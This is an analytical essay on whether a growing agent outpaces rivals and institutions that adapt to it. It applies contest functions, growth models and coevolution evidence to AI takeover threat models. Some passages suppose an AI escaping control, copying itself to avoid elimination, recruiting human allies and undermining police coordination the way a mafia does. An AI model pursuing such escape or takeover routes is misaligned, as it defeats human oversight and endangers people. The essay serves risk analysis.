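# Red Queen dynamics: whether a rising agent gains on rivals, defenders and institutions that adapt to it

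## The argument that a growing agent must come to dominate, and the objection to it

In Red Queen dynamics, every side in a contest keeps improving and nobody gains much ground on anybody else. The evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen took the image from Lewis Carroll in 1973, and writers on economics, military strategy and online fraud have since borrowed it. In the debate over artificial intelligence, many people fear that an AI system that survives and keeps growing more capable will eventually dominate the rest of the world. The Red Queen objection is that the rest of the world will adapt in the meantime.

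The fear applies to any rising agent, not just AI. A rising agent is an actor, such as a firm, a state or a species, whose capability is growing and which might come to dominate. In its simplest form, the argument has three steps.

1. The rising agent persists. Nobody destroys it, shuts it down or breaks it up.
2. Its capability keeps growing and does not level off.
3. Therefore it eventually dominates everyone else.

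Steps 1 and 2 establish that, given long enough, the agent will pass any fixed level of ability, including the present abilities of all its opponents combined. But the agent will face its opponents as they are by then, so step 3 also requires that they do not keep up. People who find the argument obvious tend to leave this premise out.

### Absolute capability and relative advantage

Trees in a forest show why the extra premise matters. They compete for light, and a tree that outgrows its neighbours gets more of it, so the neighbours grow too. *The Red Queen Principle* (Heylighen, 1993) describes how all the trees grow taller but gather on average the same amount of sunlight as before, while using far more resources to hold themselves up. A tree's height in metres is its absolute capability, which is what it can do measured against a fixed standard. Its relative advantage is how much better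 it does than its present neighbours in the contest for light. A 30-metre oak among 20-metre neighbours has a large relative advantage. If they all reach 40 metres, the oak has no relative advantage, although it is a third taller than before.

Some arithmetic makes the missing premise more exact. Let A be the rising agent's capability, B that of its strongest opponent, and the lead the ratio A/B. Step 2 concerns only A. Suppose both sides improve by 50% a year. After ten years the rising agent is more than fifty times as capable as when it started, but the ratio has not changed. If the opponent improves by only 40% a year, the ratio grows by about 7% a year, which doubles the lead in ten years and makes it tenfold in a little over thirty. Capability has no natural unit, so these figures are only illustrative, but the reasoning counts against both the argument and the objection. Growth by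 itself does not produce a lead, and even good adaptation only postpones an overwhelming lead if it is always slightly too slow.

### What would count as domination, and why it matters for AI

An overwhelming lead is usually called a "decisive strategic advantage", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines it as a level of "technological and other advantages" sufficient to enable its holder to achieve complete world domination. Whether an advantage is decisive depends on what others have. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that the holder may need to be safe from future attacks as well as existing ones. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale makes the comparison with others explicit in a working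 definition, under which an actor has such an advantage if it has the ability, and plausibly the political will, to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own. By that definition, a lead becomes decisive when it lets the leader stop others from adapting.

Bostrom explains why the question matters by comparing humans with gorillas. Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Humans might depend in the same way on a machine that surpassed their intelligence. If survival and growth were enough for dominance, a single system whose aims conflicted with human interests would eventually dominate if it escaped control and stayed free, however weak it was when it escaped. If the world adapts, people might contain the same system much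 as they contain organised crime, though it would remain a serious danger.

An AI could still do terrible harm without coming to dominate. One that destroyed most of humanity and perished in the attempt would not have had a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) therefore introduces a lower threshold, the "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. This covers cases such as an AI that launches its plan too early and kills hundreds of millions of people. Sotala adds that a system that acts against its creators may not be trying to take over the world. Its aim might only be to gain more room to act, or protection against takeover by a more powerful AI. So the Red Queen objection, even where it is sound, is a reason to doubt that an AI would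 end up in control, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would cause a catastrophe.

In 2014, Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* opened an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter on decisive advantage. Participants debated how much a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to improve to outcompete the rest of the world, and the suggested answer was a ten-thousandfold increase in productivity. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of total world output, and that a thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant, diegocaleiro, thought the requirement too strong, because an agent need not outproduce the whole economy if it can overpower a particular part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Both points seem right. A small agent can become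 far more capable and still be small relative to the rest of the world, but the lead it needs depends on which contest it chooses.

### Where the image comes from

In Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, Alice runs hand in hand with the Red Queen until she is out of breath, only to find that they are still under the tree where they began. The Queen explains that in her country "it takes all the running *you* can do, to keep in the same place", and that anyone who wants to get somewhere else must run at least twice as fast. People who quote the line often leave off this second part, which is a fair statement of what the dominance argument requires. The rising agent has to improve faster than the rivals, defenders and institutions that are adapting to it.

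Van Valen, who taught at the University of Chicago, used the scene in a paper called "A New Evolutionary Law". He had found in the fossil record that long-established groups of organisms seemed about as likely to die out as young ones, and he wanted to explain why millions of years of adaptation had not made them safer. He proposed that other species make up a large part of any species' environment. When prey become faster, their predators must improve their speed or eyesight to do as well as before, which in turn makes life harder for the prey. OxfordStrat's *Leigh Van Valen* reproduces the central claim that every species is playing a roughly zero-sum game with the rest, meaning that any player's gain equals the losses of the others.

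The phrase later took on other meanings. Evolutionary geneticists used the idea of constantly shifting fitness to explain why sexual reproduction exists, which the science blogger rpg (2010), in *The Original Red Queen’s Hypothesis*, calls "something a bit different". Some biologists now keep the name for a particular kind of cycling between hosts and parasites. Here the phrase has the broad sense of continuing improvement on all sides that leaves relative advantage roughly unchanged.

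### A strong objection and a modest one

People who appeal to the Red Queen may mean either of two things. The strong version is that a rising agent's lead never grows, because others adapt to it. *Reining in the Red Queen* (Vermeij and Roopnarine, 2013) critically re-examines the biological form of this claim, which is that if all the species in a community adapt continuously, no single species can gain a long-term advantage. If this were true of every contest, the dominance argument would always fail, whatever the details of the particular agent.

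Van Valen's zero-sum premise does not imply that a rising agent can never gain on its rivals, because one player in a zero-sum game can keep winning until the others have nothing left. The lead stays constant only if the losers also respond fully and in time. Sometimes they don't. Gorillas, for example, never evolved a response to human intelligence. A participant in Grace's reading group cited the Spanish conquests in sixteenth-century America, in which a few hundred men under Cortés, and then a few hundred more under Pizarro, brought down empires of millions. Others replied that imported disease was a major cause of the Spanish victories and that large numbers of local rebels joined the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, answered that an AI could find local allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of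 them. Whatever the relative importance of these causes, the Aztec and Inca states did not adapt fast enough to save themselves, so it is wrong to say that a rising agent never gains on its rivals.

The modest version of the objection, that adaptation often stops the lead from growing, is much easier to defend but proves less. It allows that some rising agents will dominate, and denies only that an agent's survival and growth are enough to show that it will. Christiano took a position of this kind in the same discussion. He thought that very fast changes in capability could give an AI project a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise, but that without such changes there was little reason to regard AI as exceptional. He also said he would be quite surprised if the world were still completely unprepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible. The strength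 of the modest objection depends on whether predictions like this one, about how attentive people and governments will be, are correct.

Careful proponents of the dominance argument supply the missing premise, usually by appealing to speed. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good noted that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing machines, so it could build a more intelligent successor, which could do the same again. If this cycle carried a system from human level to far beyond it within hours or weeks (a "fast takeoff"), its rivals would have no time to respond. But pimpale argues that present kinds of systems need lengthy training, which suggests a rise over months or years at best, with several projects advancing together and none far ahead. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point after which a system's own work accounts for most of its improvement. Grace argued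 that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar pace.

Grace also asked what makes intelligence different from money, which can be invested to get more money but is expected to grow steadily rather than explosively. The comparison tests the dominance argument well, because a patient investor can satisfy steps 1 and 2 for decades without coming to own the world, since everybody else's savings are compounding too. One reply in the group was that a machine using its intelligence to improve its own cognitive architecture has found an entirely new field of investment, and that the growth of the modern economy, which looks steady from inside, would look explosive to anyone from a premodern one. If that is correct, the missing premise holds for as long as the rising agent has the new field to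 itself, which depends on how soon others enter it.

### Who does the adapting

Three kinds of adapter stand behind the Red Queen objection, and they interfere with the dominance argument in different places.

Competitors copy the rising agent or improve on it, which raises B in the notation above. For some years after 1945, for example, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several American hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war while the chance lasted. pimpale writes that both governments knew it would not last, because the Soviet Union was working on its own bomb with information from its spies. As Soviet bombers and then missiles came into service, the prospect of striking without massive retaliation dwindled. Copying of this sort protects the competitor, but not necessarily bystanders. Two AI systems could keep pace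 with each other while both pulled steadily further ahead of the humans around them.

Defenders can close the weaknesses that a rising agent's capability exploits without matching the agent themselves. When a software company repairs a flaw, an intruder who relied on it is as skilled as before but has one fewer way to break in. This is a simple form of counter-adaptation, a change in one party that reduces the benefit another party gets from its own earlier change. Such defence may work better against familiar threats than new ones. A participant in Grace's group said that computer networks, like populations with immunity, are more or less safe from standard attack methods but still open to attacks tailored to them by an intelligence agency or an AI.

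Institutions such as courts, police forces, regulators and alliances of states can act directly on the first two steps of the argument, by shutting the rising agent down or cutting off what it needs to grow. Christiano thought that if a firm came to dominate the economy, other people would be much more likely to seize a good part of what it owned than to let it plunder them. Rival states might act before an agent became dominant. If they believed that an AI project was about to give another country a decisive advantage, they would have a strong incentive to sabotage it, and pimpale judges frontier AI development to be quite vulnerable to both physical attack and cyberattack.

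But institutions' ability to restrain an agent depends on people acting together, and a capable opponent can undermine their coordination. In the exchange with Christiano, diegocaleiro pointed to the Italian mafia, which runs legitimate businesses, controls part of law enforcement and destroys key points of coordination in the rest of the police. He saw no reason why an AI would not use similar methods. An agent that used them would grow stronger while making its opponents slower to respond.

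Rivals, defenders and institutions always take some time to respond effectively to a new capability. A rising agent that can do what it wants in that time has no need to hold its lead afterwards. The United States held its atomic monopoly for years and chose not to use it for conquest, but another holder, or a shorter war, might have led to a different result.

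## How growing capability does or does not become relative advantage

A lead in capability matters only insofar as it affects the outcome of a contest. An agent twice as capable as its opponent might win almost every time, or only slightly more often than it loses. If both sides then become ten times as capable, its chance of winning might rise or stay the same. Economists who study conflict model this with a contest function, a formula that calculates each side's chance of winning from both sides' capabilities.

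### Two contest functions

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared the two standard formulas. Let x be the rising agent's capability, y its opponent's, and p the rising agent's chance of winning. Gordon Tullock had already used the ratio form to study lobbyists competing for government favours:

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

Hirshleifer proposed the difference form as an alternative:

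p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − y)))

Here e is about 2.718, and the constants m and k set how strongly the outcome depends on capability. The outcome depends only on the ratio x/y in the ratio form, and only on the gap x − y in the difference form. Suppose m is 1 and k is 0.5.

| Capabilities of the two sides | Ratio form | Difference form |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 62% |
| 20 and 10 | 67% | 99% |

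These inputs, and those in the worked examples below, are invented for illustration. Tenfold growth on both sides leaves the odds of winning unchanged under the ratio form, as the Red Queen objection predicts, but under the difference form it turns the rising agent from a modest favourite into a near-certain winner. So when two sides grow at the same rate, the weaker one is safe from losing ground only if the contest has something like the ratio form.

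Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) explain in *Economics of Conflict* that the two forms correspond to two kinds of luck. Suppose that the side that performs better wins. If performance is capability plus a random amount, the difference form follows, given a suitable distribution of luck. If performance is capability multiplied by a random amount, the ratio form follows. A storm that sinks five ships whatever the size of the fleet is additive luck, and large fleets can ignore it. A storm that sinks a tenth of any fleet is multiplicative luck, and it matters no less when both sides build more ships.

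The constant m, which economists often call decisiveness, matters as much as the choice of form. A rising agent with a steady 10% lead wins 52% of the time when m = 1, 72% when m = 10, and 99% when m = 50. As m grows without limit, the larger side always wins, which is the assumption in Frederick Lanchester's equations of military combat. A rising agent can therefore gain relative advantage without widening its lead if a change in technology makes the contest more decisive.

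How one measures capability also matters. The odds of winning are (x/y)^m in the ratio form and e^(k(x − y)) in the difference form, so the ratio form is the difference form applied to the logarithms of capability. A test score that rises by ten points with every tenfold increase in computing power is one such logarithmic measure. If two systems both improve but stay ten points apart on this test, the ratio of their computing power stays constant while the absolute gap in computing power grows. People who disagree about whether a lead is widening may therefore be using different scales.

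### Which contests resemble which form

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit fighting under close to ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He thought the difference form suited contests in which the loser can retreat to a refuge, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. His examples were military, but he thought the same applied to lawsuits and political campaigns.

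His main reason was how each form treats a side that makes no effort. Under the ratio form, that side loses everything to an opponent who makes any effort at all. Under the difference form, it keeps some chance of winning, or some share of the prize, because even an unresisted conqueror must spend effort to find and carry off all the spoils. Hirshleifer pointed out that countries do sometimes surrender, and sometimes leave each other in peace. If both sides choose their effort to maximise their own gain, both outcomes can be stable under the difference form, but neither can be under the ratio form, because the smallest effort would take the whole prize from an opponent who makes none.

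Balanced growth heavily favours the leader in the form with refuges for the loser because the refuges have a fixed size. With k = 0.5, a side with no capability has a 38% chance against an opponent with a capability of 1, but less than 1% against an opponent with a capability of 10. Mountains that shelter guerrillas from an army on foot may not shelter them from one with aircraft. If hiding places improve as fast as the means of searching them, k falls as capability rises, and the result moves back towards the ratio form.

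The difference form also resembles contests in which the harm comes from whatever gets past the defence. If each interceptor stops exactly one missile, ten missiles against nine interceptors let one through. A thousand against nine hundred let through a hundred, which could destroy a country, even though the ratio of attack to defence is the same. Contests for shares of something fixed, such as two firms advertising to the same customers, look more like the ratio form, since doubling both budgets may leave each firm with the customers it had.

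Many real contests favour one side even when the two are equally capable. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that this side is typically the defender. The advantage can be represented by giving the defender's capability extra weight. If that weight is three, an attacker with twice the defender's capability wins 40% of the time (with m = 1), and needs three times the capability to have an even chance. The defender's advantage therefore raises the lead that a rising agent needs, but it does not increase as the agent grows.

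Stalemate also protects the weaker side, but that protection may be less durable. One formula in their survey allows for draws by adding a constant to the denominator, which stays fixed as capabilities grow. With capabilities of 2 and 1, and a constant of 1, the stronger side wins half the time, the weaker side wins a quarter, and a quarter of contests end in a draw. With capabilities of 20 and 10, the stronger side is still twice as likely to win as to lose, but draws fall to about 3% and the weaker side loses about 65% of contests instead of half.

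In 2006 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of these functions. Economists have since worked on how to estimate them, but nobody has measured m or k for a contest between an advanced AI system and the people trying to restrain it. Claims that a given lead would or would not be decisive therefore rest on guesses about these numbers, usually unstated.

### When the weaker side fights harder

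In Hirshleifer's formulas, x and y are the resources each side commits to the contest, which may be much less than it has. In *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991), he observed that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer ones, although one might expect the strong to grow ever stronger. His explanation was that the poorer side has good reason to put a larger share of its resources into the conflict.

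Garfinkel and Skaperdas derive the effect in a simple model in which each side divides its resources between arms and production, and the winner takes everything both have produced. Suppose one side has 100 units, the other has 60, and the ratio form applies with m = 1. Each side then does best by putting 40 units into arms, which is two-fifths of the richer side's resources and two-thirds of the poorer side's. They have equal chances of winning the 80 units of output. When their arms are equal, one more unit of arms reduces total output by the same amount and improves the chances of the side that adds it by the same amount, whichever side that is. The richer side has enough resources to arm more heavily than its rival, but the lost output would outweigh its better chance of winning.

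This equality breaks down if the gap in resources is too large. With m = 1, the poorer side needs more than a third of the richer side's resources to match its arms. If the resources are 100 and 20, the poorer side puts all 20 into arms, and the richer side responds with about 29 and wins 59% of the time. Those odds are only about three to two, despite a fivefold advantage in resources. The gap at which equality breaks down shrinks as the contest becomes more decisive. With m = 4, the poorer side needs two-thirds of its rival's resources to stay level, which fits Hirshleifer's conclusion that the richer side gains relatively only when decisiveness is high enough.

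A very large prize also undermines the paradox. In the lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, two nations that fight equally well compete for an outside prize. Each does best by spending a quarter of the prize's value, however much richer one of them is, so the poorer nation stays level only while it has that much to spend. If the prize is worth sixteen times everything the poorer nation has, it spends all of its resources and still wins only one time in four against a rich opponent. If neither nation has a quarter of the prize's value, both spend everything, and their rewards are in proportion to their resources. The contest that worries people most is over control of the world. That prize would be of this last sort, so the paradox probably gives the weaker side the least help there.

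The same survey, however, shows that greater general capability can make a side less likely to win a conflict. Suppose two sides have equal resources and make arms equally well, but one is four times as productive at everything else. With m = 1, the more productive side wins only a third of the time. It gives up four times as much output as its rival for each unit of resources it diverts to arms, so it makes fewer of them. An agent that becomes better at useful work may therefore become weaker in a fight, at least while it cares about the work it gives up and has not also become better at fighting. The second condition seems doubtful for AI, since a system that becomes better at engineering will often become better at making weapons.

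All this assumes the ratio form. Under the difference form, a side that is far enough behind may stop trying. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, a prize is worth 400 to one party and 100 to the other. The first spends about 66, and the second spends nothing and settles for a 7% share.

Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, follows such incentives over time. In his model, players invest in power to raise their chance of winning a repeated conflict over resources, and that power declines without upkeep. He names two opposing forces. Under the "Red Queen effect", closely matched players push each other to accumulate power, but none can get ahead of the rest. Under the "discouragement effect", players far ahead or far behind have little reason to widen or close the gap. Both effects appear in the difference form, where a small increase in capability raises the chance of winning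 in proportion to p(1 − p), which is largest when the sides are level. With k = 0.5, an extra unit of capability raises the chance of winning nearly forty times as much when opponents are evenly matched as when they are 10 units apart.

So the same incentives can produce a lasting balance or a runaway winner, depending on where the sides start. *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about the contest between a country's elites and its civil society. If society starts out strong relative to the elites, the state stays weak. Other starting points lead to despotism, or to a state and a society that strengthen together. Papazyan notes that despots in that model end up with less power than they would under continued competition, because nobody forces them to keep building it. A rising agent that has discouraged its opponents may therefore slow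 down too.

Papazyan's main result is that in a large enough society, equality becomes unstable, and power falls into the hands of a few unless something intervenes. If a hundred equal players each have a 1% chance of winning, p(1 − p) is about 0.01 for each of them, compared with 0.25 for two equal rivals, so nobody has much reason to keep up. A player that edges ahead gains more from its next unit of power than the others do, and this gain keeps growing until its chance of winning reaches a half. These results are theoretical and assume that players act separately, and a coalition could behave quite differently. But they suggest that two well-matched rivals may hold each other in check better than a hundred small ones.

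### How growth laws widen or preserve a lead

Contest functions describe a single moment, but the dominance argument is about change over time. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, distinguished three patterns of progress in a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. If every AI grows exponentially, existing ratios of power persist. If growth is superexponential, so that the percentage rate rises, a small lead grows. In his worst case, a discovery such as an algorithm or a form of nanotechnology gives one agent an immediate leap, which it uses to find all the other improvements before anyone else.

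Under exponential growth, a side's percentage growth rate does not depend on its size. The standard example of superexponential growth is hyperbolic growth, in which the rate is proportional to size. An agent that starts at Y0 then follows

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where k is a growth constant unrelated to the k in the contest function. Suppose that k = 0.1, that time is in years, and that the two sides start at 2 and 1.

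| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |
| 4.9 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 |

Both sides grow by the same law with the same constant, and the leader pulls away only because it started ahead. This is hard to notice for most of the period. After two years the ratio of their capabilities has risen only from 2 to 2.7, and an observer might conclude that the follower was nearly keeping pace. The formula would make the leader infinitely capable in year 5, so the law must stop applying before then.

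In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson uses this law to examine whether the country that leads in AI could reach a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. In recent history countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, which leaves their relative sizes unchanged. He argues that artificial general intelligence, which he takes to include the automation of both mental and physical labour, would change this. Countries could spend their output on more labour in the form of computers and robots, which would produce more output, so growth would accelerate. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect a significant acceleration. If growth did accelerate this way and countries neither traded nor copied one another, the largest economy would in time produce nearly everything.

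Trade is the first difficulty Davidson considers. When two countries trade extensively, they grow as a single economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the countries producing the other 75% could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than 50% of world output, either alone or with allies. Davidson thinks this is within reach. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (The rise would have to be in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since a 25% share cannot grow eightfold.) The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

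Passing the 50% threshold helps the leader less than it might seem. Under hyperbolic growth, a country that starts with 51% of world output must grow about 2,400-fold before it produces 99%, while one that starts with 70% must grow about 74-fold. A bare majority is enough only if growth keeps accelerating through a several-thousandfold expansion without meeting a limit, so for most purposes the size of the initial lead still matters a great deal.

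No country is self-sufficient. Making advanced computer chips takes many steps in different countries, and a leader that cut itself off would have to recreate the steps done elsewhere. In Davidson's example, a complete break temporarily cuts everyone's output to a third, so the leader's share doesn't change. He thinks the leader would more likely separate gradually, or use the threat of a break to get terms of trade that let it keep pulling ahead. If output were doubling every year or faster, a temporary loss would matter little.

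Davidson also considers whether members of a dominant bloc would fear setting a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to begin. He replies that a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. He is most convinced by the objection that followers would copy the leader's technology, which leaves him unsure whether the argument succeeds.

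If technology reaches a limit, the leader stops growing and others catch up. Davidson suggests that before that happens, the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns, mainly in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. But a country with 60% of world output may be able to claim only 60% of those resources, in which case expansion would preserve its lead without increasing it.

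### What a delay costs

In the table above, the follower reaches the leader's starting capability of 2 in year 5. It is on exactly the same curve as the leader and stays five years behind. The ratio of their capabilities rises sharply because five years of progress multiplies capability by an ever larger factor.

Suppose the leader's capability grows exponentially, doubling every D years, and the follower reaches each level L years after the leader. The follower now has the capability the leader had L years ago. Since then the leader's capability has doubled L/D times, so the follower trails by a factor of 2^(L/D).

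If followers lag the leader by one year and capability doubles every two years, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.4, which gives it a 59% chance of winning under the ratio form with m = 1. If capability doubles every three months, the factor is 16 and the chance is 94%. The same lag therefore leaves followers much weaker relative to the leader when capability grows faster. To keep the ratio constant, they must shorten their lag in proportion to the doubling time. They might manage this if the lag consists of research that AI can also accelerate, but probably not if it consists of waiting for a law to pass or a power station to open.

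How much a leader gains before its rivals catch up depends on how fast it grows. In an appendix, Davidson imagines a company that has a temporary monopoly on the best AI and wants to own more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion of it. The company starts with $1 trillion and keeps its monopoly for nine more months. If its capital doubles every month, it ends with $512 trillion and succeeds. If its capital doubles once a year, it ends with about $1.7 trillion. Davidson originally expected a doubling time of about a year soon after artificial general intelligence, and bet against the company. He later wrote that faster doubling was more plausible than he had thought, because AI would first have rapidly improved its own software.

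The doubling time is irrelevant to the step-like progress Buterin describes. If a discovery makes its owner a hundred times as capable and a rival repeats it after six months, the owner has a hundredfold lead for six months and then none. The importance of that lead depends on whether the owner can do anything irreversible while it lasts. It could find the next step, as Buterin fears, or stop its rival from finding the first.

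### Repeated chances

A rising agent whose lead never widens may still win if it gets enough chances. Suppose the balance is stable and the agent has a 1% chance of taking over each year, independent of previous years. The chance that it takes over within a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and within five centuries it is over 99%. A proponent of the dominance argument can therefore concede that the agent's opponents keep up with it indefinitely and still conclude that it will eventually win.

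The calculation leaves out the agent's own risks. Suppose that each year it has a 1% chance of taking over and a 4% chance of being eliminated for good. Whenever the contest ends, there is a one in five chance that it ends in takeover, so the agent's chance of ever winning is 20%. In general, with a yearly chance a of takeover and b of elimination, this chance is a/(a + b). More time does not raise it, because the agent can also be eliminated in that time. For an agent with capable enemies, persistence, the first step of the dominance argument, is the step that most needs proof. A system that could copy itself widely enough to cut its yearly risk of elimination from 4% to 1% would raise its chance of eventually winning from 20% to 50% without getting any better at taking over.

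However, eliminating one agent does not help for long if another with the same prospects immediately takes its place. The world then faces a 1% risk of takeover every year, as before, and the chance of one within a century is back to 63%. An organisation that shuts down dangerous AI systems one at a time also needs to make later ones rarer or less dangerous.

The outlook changes if the chance of takeover falls over time, for example because defenders learn from each failed attempt. Suppose the yearly chance starts at 1% and falls by 5% of its value each year, to 0.95% in the second year and about 0.9% in the third. The total chance of a takeover over all future time, with no elimination, is then about 18%. If the yearly chance instead grew by 5% a year because the agent was gaining on its opponents, the total would be close to 90% within fifty years.

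The yearly chance of takeover must also fall fast enough. If it is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, it approaches zero, but takeover is still certain eventually because the yearly chances add up to infinity. This matters more in theory than in practice, since with these numbers the risk is only 5% over the first century and about 13% over a million years.

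Finally, these calculations treat each year's 1% chance as independent, which is right if the 1% represents luck, such as the chance that a guard falls asleep on the night of an attempt. But the 1% often represents ignorance. Someone who says that an AI system has a 1% chance of taking over may mean that it probably cannot, with a 1% chance that this judgement is wrong. If the system's abilities and its opponents' defences then stay the same, its chance of taking over within a century is still 1%, not 63%, and each year in which it tries and fails is some evidence that it cannot succeed.

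## How counter-adaptation cancels gains: evidence from coevolution

Whether a rising agent's yearly chance of winning goes up or down depends largely on how its opponents respond. Biologists can observe such responses in coevolution, where two species evolve in reaction to each other. Much of the clearest evidence comes from bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them, because researchers can let the two evolve together for hundreds of generations and freeze samples of both along the way.

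### The cycle and what it needs

A phage attaches to a particular molecule on a bacterium's surface, injects its genes, and copies itself until the cell bursts. If one bacterium in ten million already carries a mutation that changes this molecule, a phage added to a flask of 100 million bacteria would kill all but ten. If the survivors double every hour, their descendants would refill the flask in about 23 hours, and almost all of them would be resistant. The phage would be as capable as before but have almost nothing left to infect. A mutant phage that could attach to the altered molecule would then spread without competition from the original phage, and the cycle would begin again.

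The harm an attacker does selects for resistance to it. If the phage kills 90% of susceptible cells in each generation, the ratio of resistant to susceptible cells rises tenfold per generation, and a resistant type that starts at one in ten million becomes as common as the susceptible type in seven generations. If the phage kills only 10%, this takes about 150 generations. So a very harmful trait tends to lose its value sooner than a mildly harmful one, provided that some of its victims survive.

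The cycle also needs useful variation on both sides, and this often runs out. In early laboratory studies, mostly of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, coevolution stopped after half to one and a half cycles, according to *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*. Each time, a resistant bacterium appeared that the phage could not evolve to infect. A bacterium can become resistant by losing or altering a surface molecule, but the phage has to gain the ability to attach to something new, and fewer mutations can do that. Dennehy (2012), in *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?*, cites an estimate by Richard Lenski and Bruce Levin that a suitable phage mutant would take more than seven years to appear in one small culture vessel.

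Counter-adaptation also requires the two sides to keep meeting. *Bacteria–phage (co)evolution is constrained in a synthetic community across multiple bacteria–phage pairs* compared bacteria grown with only their phage to the same bacteria and phage grown among other species. When the bacterium *Ochrobactrum* grew with only its phage, 54% of the sampled cells were resistant to the original phage by the second week. In the mixed community, resistance appeared only in the sixth week, in 4% of sampled cells. One plausible reason is that a phage meets its host less often when other species are present.

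Finally, the harm must depend on traits that the victims can pass on. If a parasite killed at random, the survivors would be no more resistant than the dead. Auld, Hall and Duffy (2012), in *Epidemiology of a Daphnia-Multiparasite System and Its Implications for the Red Queen*, found that whether a bacterial parasite infected a North American water flea depended strongly on the particular strains of flea and parasite, and that infection did great harm. But a yeast infected the fleas more often, and fleas that resisted the yeast were no more likely than others to resist the bacterium. Yeast infections might therefore determine which fleas survived, and the population might evolve little in response to the bacterium.

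Even when all these conditions hold, one side may have much more at stake. A fox that loses a chase misses a meal, but a rabbit that loses dies, so selection for speed acts more strongly on rabbits. Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, therefore expect lasting coevolution mainly where selection acts about equally strongly on both sides, as it does for most parasites and hosts, and for predators whose prey can hurt them, such as snakes that eat poisonous newts. They think competition for resources is generally unlikely to sustain the cycle, because competing species tend to evolve to use different resources. This limits Van Valen's original idea, which didn't distinguish between competitors and enemies.

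### Fisher's deteriorating environment

Decades before Van Valen, the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher explained why constant improvement need not lead to growing success. Biologists measure an organism's fitness by the number of surviving offspring it can expect to leave. Fisher's "fundamental theorem", published in 1930, is that natural selection raises average fitness at a rate equal to the heritable variation in fitness within the population (strictly, the additive genetic variance). That rate is never negative, so populations ought to become more and more successful. In *Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (1992), Steven Frank and Montgomery Slatkin explained that Fisher meant this as only one part of the total change:

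change in average fitness = gain from selection − deterioration of the environment

Fisher counted competitors as part of the environment, so in a growing forest, each tree's environment deteriorates as its neighbours cast more shade.

The second term must be large. If selection raised average fitness by 2% per generation and nothing offset the gain, after a thousand generations each individual would leave about 400 million times as many surviving offspring as its ancestors did. Populations do not grow like that for long, so changes in the environment must cancel almost all of the gain from selection.

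However, the equation does not show what cancels the gain in fitness, which could be overcrowding or drought as well as improved enemies. A species that had wiped out all its rivals and filled its habitat would also have a steady population, and therefore no further growth in average fitness. So Fisher's argument explains how a population can improve without growing, but it is not evidence that the population's opponents are keeping up.

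### Van Valen's law and the disputes about it

Van Valen based his law, that old groups of organisms are as likely to die out as young ones, on fossil evidence of the lifespans of 25,000 taxonomic groups, according to the Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* describes his method, which came from the study of populations. For each type of organism, he plotted the proportion of groups that survived to each age, with the proportion on a logarithmic scale. If 10% of the remaining genera die out every million years, 90% survive for one million years, 81% for two million and 35% for ten million, and the plot is a straight line. The line would steepen if the risk of extinction rose with age and flatten if it fell.

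The lines were roughly straight for groups with a similar way of life. If the law holds, fifty million years of survival and adaptation would not improve a lineage's chance of surviving the next million, which counts against the first step of the dominance argument.

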